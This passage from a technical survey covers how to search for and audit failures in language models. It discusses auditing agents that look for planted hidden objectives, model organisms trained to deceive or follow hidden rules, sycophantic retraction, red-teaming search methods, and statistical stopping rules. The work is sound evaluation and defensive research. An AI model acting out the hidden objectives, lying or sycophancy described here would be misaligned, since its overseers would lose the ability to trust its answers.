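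More queries don't guarantee success, though. The agent did worse with Petri's transcripts than without them, even though the transcripts took up to 4,770 target queries per model (106 scenarios, three attempts each, up to 15 turns), or about 300 for each of the 16 runs that shared them.

Two other features probably raise the scores. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the published averages appear to include those 12. The benchmark also allows ten guesses, which makes prior exposure a serious problem for future users. An auditor trained on the list of 14 behaviors could submit ten of them without sending a query and identify the right behavior in 71% of the models, beating the best tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is older than the benchmark, so it can't have been trained on the list, but newer models may have been.

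### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic described three agents it had built while testing Claude Opus 4. The first, an investigator, tried to find a model's hidden objective and succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Anthropic's summary of the work doesn't give the number of target queries, so the effort behind this gain can only be estimated by the number of investigations. According to Boyer, the combining agent started from ten earlier reports. If its own investigation was about as long as the others, pooling used 11 investigations to raise the success rate by a factor of 3.2, which is less than a third as many successes per investigation as running one investigator.

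If ten investigators each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. The agent that combined their reports succeeded only 42% of the time. Either the investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining agent sometimes received the right answer and chose another. Still, a tester with ten conflicting reports doesn't know which one to believe, so part of the extra budget goes toward choosing between them. A fair test would compare pooling with one investigator that has 11 times the usual budget, and with a simple vote among the ten reports.

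Pooling looks better if time is the main constraint. Each investigation took three to eight hours, and the first ten can run at once, so pooling only roughly doubles the wait. These results don't apply to a tester who can only query the model, because the investigator needed interpretability tools or a search of the training data to win.

The second agent writes tests for a behavior described to it. In 88% of runs, its tests correctly distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. The third holds conversations with a target to look for any worrying behavior, and it found seven of ten planted ones. According to Boyer's notes, it made two attempts for each of 255 starting instructions, or 510 conversations, and kept the 60 most worrying, which people then had to read. Both agents had trouble with subtle behaviors such as self-promotion, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils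 auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

The ten behaviors came from system prompts, and Boyer notes that the third agent sometimes used the target's instructions to uncover the behavior, which wouldn't work on a natural failure. Anthropic also acknowledges that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for the final test, although it took steps to limit overfitting.

### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

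Planted behaviors may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviors and found that their activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. This mainly helps auditors with white-box access. But a planted behavior also has one cause and a short description, while a natural failure may be spread over many situations that nobody has named.

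Planting a hidden rule in a model can also damage the model, which makes it harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when answering questions such as whether to buy a car. Their general conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Some had learned to answer only yes or no, so an auditor who asked for a reason didn't get one. Wang and colleagues retrained the models using pairs of better and worse responses, which restored most of the lost quality.

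They also suggest mixing the planted model with the original one:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁

Here *W*₀ is the original model's weights, *W*₁ is the planted model's, and *q* is between 0 and 1. A lower *q* makes the model more natural but weakens the behavior. Organizers can look for the lowest *q* at which the behavior is still reliable.

The training method can change which auditing tools seem to work. *AuditBench* found this with its document-trained models, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found it for interpretability tools on models with harmless quirks. The direction of the bias can vary, since one tool worked better on the models closest to the original when Wang and colleagues reran part of that study.

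*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that fine-tuning shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes, so a model trained to lie may have learned a reflex rather than a strategy. Such reflexes could also distort a comparison of search methods. If a planted behavior appears only when the input contains an exact trigger, there are no near misses, and methods that learn from graded scores lose their main advantage. Natural failures such as sycophancy often produce near misses, like the wavering answers in the tennis example.

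Planted behaviors are still the best way to measure what a search misses. To find out whether the ranking of methods holds for natural failures, the organizers have to run the same methods on unmodified models and have people check the results.

### A concrete benchmark

The following design compares in-context search, evolutionary search, Bayesian optimization, reinforcement learning and best-of-N. It uses harmless failures of six types:

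- retracting a correct answer when the user objects
- approving of a flawed argument
- stopping partway through a long list
- ignoring something the user said earlier
- bringing up an unrelated subject, such as goblins
- recommending one product or ingredient too often

For each type, the organizers fine-tune a copy of an open model with 20 planted failure modes, each with its own trigger. One copy might retract correct answers when the user claims to be an eyewitness, when the user mentions a textbook, and in 18 other situations. The triggers should be loose enough to allow near misses. Each copy has a matching model without the planted failures.

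The triggers also need to vary in rarity. Suppose there are 20 modes in four groups of five, and a best-of-N query hits each mode with probability 1 in 100 in the first group, 1 in 1,000 in the second, 1 in 10,000 in the third and 1 in 100,000 in the fourth. Best-of-N then finds an average of 3.7 modes in 100 queries, 8.7 in 1,000 and 13.6 in 10,000, so a better method could find more at every budget. The organizers can set these rates without querying the target by having the proposer write a large number of inputs and counting how many contain each trigger.

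Five methods, six types and five seeds make 150 runs at each budget. With budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the main searches use

150 × (100 + 1,000 + 10,000) = 1,665,000 queries

Reading the smaller budgets off the 10,000-query runs would save only 10% of this. It would also be unfair to methods that behave differently when they know their budget is small. Tuning and checking add more:

| Purpose | Target queries |
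|---|---|
| Main searches | 1,665,000 |
| Tuning, 20,000 per method on two other failure types | 100,000 |
| One 1,000-query run per method on each clean twin | 30,000 |
| Resending up to 20 failures from each main run ten times | 90,000 |
| Total | 1,885,000 |

At two cents for each query and its verdict, the queries and verdicts cost $37,700 in total. The proposer could cost much more. If each new input from in-context search costs 32 cents, as in the earlier cost breakdown, the method's 333,000 main queries add about $107,000. The organizers would probably have to shorten the history the proposer reads or use a cheaper proposer.

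The differences this design can detect depend on how much the results vary. Best-of-N would vary by about 1.3 modes from run to run by chance. Methods that build on early discoveries probably vary more, so the table assumes a standard deviation of two modes between runs. It also assumes the true gap between two methods has a standard deviation of two modes across failure types. Each figure is the average gap between two methods at one budget that the benchmark would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level.

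| Design and claim | Detectable gap, out of 20 modes |
|---|---|
| One failure type, five seeds | 4.1 |
| Six types, five seeds, claim about these six only | 1.5 |
| Six types, five seeds, claim about other types as well | 3.4 |
| Six types, ten seeds, claim about other types as well | 3.1 |
| Twelve types, five seeds, claim about other types as well | 2.1 |

At 1,000 queries, a method would therefore have to find about 12 modes, compared with 8.7 for best-of-N, before the organizers could expect to show that it is better in general. Smaller advantages may be real, but this benchmark would often fail to detect them.

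Five methods form ten pairs, so comparing every pair at three budgets takes 30 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, one or two of those comparisons would look significant by chance. The organizers should name the important comparisons in advance, such as each of the four families against best-of-N at 1,000 queries. Correcting for these four comparisons raises the smallest detectable gap from 3.4 modes to nearly five.

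Five seeds give even less information about a single rare failure mode, because each run either finds it or misses it. If one method finds the mode in four of its five runs and another finds it in none, the difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.048). If one finds it in all five runs and the other in two, the difference is not significant (*p* = 0.17).

Doubling the number of failure types helps much more than doubling the seeds, although either doubles the queries in the main searches. The 10,000-query runs use 90% of those queries. Running them with two seeds instead of five would free 900,000 queries, enough to test 32 more failure types at the two smaller budgets. The work of building and checking the planted models would then limit the number of failure types.

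## Choosing a method, dividing the budget and deciding when to stop

Nobody appears to have run a benchmark like this yet, so testers have to choose a method based on narrower experiments, and on reasoning where those experiments don't apply. The table lists a suggested first choice for common situations, along with the support for each.

| Situation | First choice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 queries, one failure wanted | A language model that revises its attempts, in short chains or a small tree | Experiments: PAIR and TAP, mostly on old models |
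| Up to about 100 queries, many kinds wanted | Fresh attempts on varied topics, without feedback | Reasoning |
| A pool of questions that other models have already answered | A surrogate that picks from the pool | Experiments: ProEval, with 100 queries |
| A large pool, a graded judge and thousands of queries | Bayesian optimization with small edits | Experiments: Bayesian Red Teaming, on old chatbots |
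| Hundreds of cheap queries or more, many kinds wanted | An archive, with a mutator that reads transcripts | Experiments: T-MAP, on AI agents |
| Thousands of queries, one narrow behavior | A trained policy | Experiments for its success rate, reasoning for its cost |
| Many targets | Old finds first, then an attacker trained on many targets | Experiments: GPT-Red, mostly on OpenAI's models |
| Access to the target's weights | Importance sampling from a steered copy, to measure rare failures | Experiments on small open models |
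| A failure rate wanted | Random sampling of realistic inputs | Mathematics |

With 50 queries and many kinds of failure to find, each follow-up uses a query that could have tested a different idea, and a surrogate or archive would have few results to work with. Prices can also change which method to choose, as in the comparison of methods A and B.

### Dividing the budget

A tester who spends every query on the search will have none left to check the results. One reasonable way to divide 1,000 queries, based on reasoning rather than experiments, is:

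| Use | Queries |
|---|---|
| Random sample of realistic inputs | 300 |
| Fresh attempts by the proposer, without feedback | 100 |
| Main search | 400 |
| Resending 20 failures ten times each | 200 |

If none of the 300 realistic inputs fails, the tester can rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. The 100 fresh attempts show how often the proposer succeeds without learning, which is the rate a search has to beat. They also provide the first scores for a surrogate or the first entries in an archive.

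### When a trained attacker pays for itself

Suppose training a policy takes *T* queries and the policy then succeeds on a share *q* of its attempts, while an untrained method succeeds on a share *r*. Finding *n* failures takes *T* + *n*/*q* queries with training and *n*/*r* without it. The totals are equal when

*n* = *T* / (1/*r* − 1/*q*)

With *T* = 5,000, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.05, the untrained method needs 20 queries per failure and the policy needs two. The policy saves 18 queries per failure, so it takes about 278 failures to save as many queries as training used.

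The break-even point is very sensitive to *r*. If five of the 100 fresh attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which puts the break-even point between 85 and 730 failures. EMBER's results show the same sensitivity. In the self-affirmation test by Huang and colleagues, one-turn training took about 7,000 queries and raised the average success rate from 2% to 42%, so it would break even after about 147 failures. Compared with an untrained method that succeeded 20% of the time, it would break even after about 2,700 failures.

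Training can compare better when cost is measured in money instead of queries. Suppose the untrained method is the history-reading proposer from the earlier cost example, which costs 34 cents per attempt, and the trained policy costs two cents per attempt. At the original success rates, finding a failure costs $6.80 without training and four cents with it. The savings cover the $100 cost of the 5,000 training queries after about 15 failures, and it takes more failures to cover the computation for training.

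The formula also leaves out failures found during training. If the success rate climbs steadily from 5% to 50% over the 5,000 queries, training produces about 1,375 failures, compared with 250 from the untrained method. A tester who logs them and cares only about the number of failures is ahead before training ends.

The result is very different when counting distinct failure modes. With a cap of three failures per mode, a policy that settles on one pattern, as EMBER's did, never reaches 278 failures. In the benchmark design with 20 planted modes, best-of-N triggers a failure on about 5.6% of queries, close to the *r* used here, and finds about 12 modes in 5,000 queries. A policy would have to uncover more than 12 modes during training to be a better use of those queries.

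Training looks more attractive once the common modes have been found. After 10,000 best-of-N queries in the same design, a new mode turns up about once in 4,400 queries. A policy rewarded for novelty would beat that rate if it found two new modes in 5,000 queries. But it would rarely get a success to learn from, so it would probably need graded rewards or a warm start.

Reusing the policy on five targets spreads the training effort across them. If the policy succeeds half the time on all five, training becomes worthwhile after about 56 failures found per target. If its success rate falls to 10% on the four new targets, the threshold rises to about 86. If the rate falls below 5%, the untrained method is better on those targets, though such a low rate is less likely with an attacker trained on many targets, such as GPT-Red.

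A policy with one pattern, trained with 5,000 queries and reused on five targets, finds at most one distinct mode on each, or five in total. With the same number of queries, best-of-N could spend 1,000 on each target and find an average of 8.7 modes per target. Reusing a policy is therefore better for checking whether several models share a known weakness than for discovering new ones.

### Letting a language model propose and a surrogate choose

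It makes sense to rely on a language model early in the search and a surrogate later. The language model can generate useful ideas before any tests have been run. The surrogate needs test results, but it can estimate how uncertain its predictions are.

In each round, a language model and a Gaussian process can each suggest a point to test. *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of combining the two.

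- *Transient* picks between them at random. With a budget of *B* rounds, it uses the surrogate's choice in round *t* with probability *t*²/*B*, up to a maximum of 1. In a search of 100 rounds, the language model chooses about six points, all in the first nine rounds.
- *Justify* accepts the language model's suggestion unless the surrogate rates it much worse than its own favorite. The allowed gap shrinks over time.
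- *Constrained* assumes that the suggestion will beat the best score the surrogate currently predicts. It draws possible scores for the suggestion from the surrogate and keeps those that would do so. The scores it keeps temporarily raise the surrogate's predictions nearby. If there are none, it ignores the suggestion.

Chang and colleagues prove that even if the language model's suggestions are useless, the total shortfall from the best possible score grows at about the same rate as in ordinary Bayesian optimization. This *no-harm* guarantee describes long-run growth, so bad suggestions can still waste queries in a short search.

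The tests used standard mathematical functions, machine-learning model tuning and a 3D printer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language model alone started well and then stalled, while the combinations beat both it and ordinary Bayesian optimization on almost every task. With GPT-5 mini, the language model alone did about as well as Bayesian optimization, so the case for an early handover may weaken as models improve. *Constrained* still had the best results on all three functions in the GPT-5 mini test.

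In a further test, the language model wrote only the starting points, and the surrogate guided the rest of the search. This beat Bayesian optimization from random starting points, but *Transient* and *Constrained* did better still, so the language model's later suggestions also helped.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more control. Its agent, Sara, can get predictions or candidates from a surrogate, change the search region, overrule the surrogate's choice and decide when to stop. Without a description of the problem, Sara roughly matched Ax, a well-tuned Bayesian optimizer. With a description, on four simulated chemical reactions, Sara's median result was 0.3 to 1.8 points below the best possible yield. Ax, which can't read a description, was 1.3 to 7.4 points below, and a language-model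 optimizer without a surrogate was 25 to 39 points below.

Brunzema and colleagues also hid the surrogate from Sara. Sara still did well on some standard functions after recognizing them despite the researchers' disguises. On random functions with 12 and 16 inputs, which it couldn't have seen before, it did clearly worse without the surrogate. The researchers also noticed that Sara tends to keep using the tools it picks early in a run, which could be a problem when a search needs varied results.

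Neither team tested its system on failure search. Both systems look for the best settings of a fixed list of parameters, whereas a prompt can be any text and a tester wants many different failures. ProEval, in which a surrogate chooses the questions that a language model builds on, is closer to the task. A tester could try a similar design, reasonable but untested, on the tennis question. The language model would write the first 50 objections on its own and then 20 candidates per round, from which the surrogate would choose the two most likely to reveal a new kind of failure.

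### What an empty search proves

Finding no failures in a random sample puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the kind of inputs sampled. An adaptive search that finds none doesn't provide this limit, because its inputs depend on earlier results and don't represent what users send.

A search that finds no failures can still count as evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how far a result should shift the odds between an unsafe model and an acceptable one. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.5%, finding no failures on a 520-prompt benchmark shifts the odds toward the acceptable model by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

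When an adaptive search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the whole search succeeds on unsafe models and on acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single empty run shifts the odds toward the model being acceptable by a factor of nine. If the search succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, the factor is only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make an empty run informative. Testers could estimate both rates by running the search on models with planted failures and on clean ones, but the estimates would be reliable only to the extent that the planted failures resemble real ones.

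### When to stop looking for new kinds

A tester who has already found several failure modes has to decide whether finding another is worth more queries. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a survey of species and gauges the remaining risk by the chance that the next input will reveal something new. The standard estimate of that chance, called Good-Turing, is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of queries. If 1,000 random queries reveal nine modes and two of them appeared only once, the chance is about 0.2%, so the next new mode should take about 500 queries.

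This is more informative than a fixed time limit. In the *STADS* experiments, testing was practically complete after about six hours for two programs but still incomplete after 48 hours for two others.

The estimate assumes random sampling. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that a search guided by feedback becomes more likely to find a given error over time, which they call adaptive bias, and they develop estimators that account for it. In searches over prompts, a method that refines each discovery will soon have found each known mode many times. The estimate then falls to zero because the method has stopped exploring, even if there are more modes to find. Before stopping, a tester should therefore try some random inputs or a different proposer.

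### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Ordinary significance tests assume a fixed sample size. A tester who recalculates after every query and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even if the model meets the standard.

Testers can estimate a model's average score with a *confidence sequence*, a series of ranges that stays valid whenever they stop testing. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and *CELEUS* (2026) both construct one for a fixed set of questions. However, a model with a high average score can still do poorly on some kinds of questions.

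In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test directly for failure modes, which they define as groups of inputs that make up at least a chosen share of use, such as 5%, and on which the model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. The auditor bets that such a group exists. In each round, the auditor uses any earlier results to pick a group, draws an input from it at random and checks whether the model answers correctly.

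Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen groups is really 60%. The auditor starts with one dollar. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the model is right exactly 85% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.85 × (0.60/0.85) + 0.15 × (0.40/0.15) = 1

So if a model meets the threshold, the auditor can't expect to make money from it, whichever groups they choose and whenever they stop, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the auditor reaches $20, they can report a failure mode with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. For example, the sequence of results wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong is enough, since it brings the total to $25.20.

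Passing a model takes longer. The auditor first claims that their strategy will find a failure mode within a set number of queries, *m*. Zhou and colleagues prove that before query *m*, no valid test can pass a sound model more often than it is allowed to pass a flawed one, because a strategy that has found nothing so far looks the same as one that is about to succeed. From query *m* onward, a second bet gains money each time the model answers correctly. If the bet assumes 95% accuracy, 27 correct answers in a row turn $1 into $20.

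Even then, the model has only passed this auditor's test. In simulated audits on science questions, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed a model that was weak at chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 questions, while one who had to learn where to look needed more. Passing rules out such a weak spot only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find one eventually and *m* is large enough. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger *m* when the risks are high or the failure modes may be rare.

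They also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its accuracy was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned from embeddings to sample the less accurate ones more often.

The method has three limitations for failure search. First, inputs must be drawn at random within each group. If a language model writes them, the result applies to the mixture that the language model produces, and the weak group may be rarer in real use than it appears. Second, the 5% limit doesn't cover judge errors. A judge that wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers would make a perfect model look 80% accurate, and the model would fail the audit. Third, certifying a very high standard still takes many queries. With a threshold of 99.9%, passing takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row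 after query *m*, about as many as ruling out a 0.1% failure rate by random sampling.

Early stopping can reduce the number of queries a fairness audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One test checked whether the share of positive predictions differed between men and women by more than five percentage points. After each query, it compared how well the data fitted a gap above five points and a gap of five points or less. It stopped when one fitted sufficiently better than the other, or after 4,000 queries.

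| True gap | Average queries | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | 191 | 100% |
| 17.1 points | 215 | 100% |
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% |
| 8.9 points | 2,412 | 70% |

All the other runs in the table were inconclusive. A test that always used 4,000 queries was right in 95% to 100% of runs. Access to the models' raw internal scores cut the average number of queries for the 9.2-point gap from 2,349 to 708, but richer access didn't consistently help on a second fairness measure.

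These audits sampled people at random, so they don't show how the test would behave if the auditor chose the queries. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also describe their stopping thresholds as practical settings without exact error guarantees. In one case, the test rejected a model in two of 20 runs even though the model met the standard.

When a model is close to the threshold, even a valid test may run out of queries before the result is conclusive. Testers should therefore decide in advance how to respond to an inconclusive result, for example with a larger budget or a delayed release. Otherwise, a developer may be tempted to treat that result as a pass.
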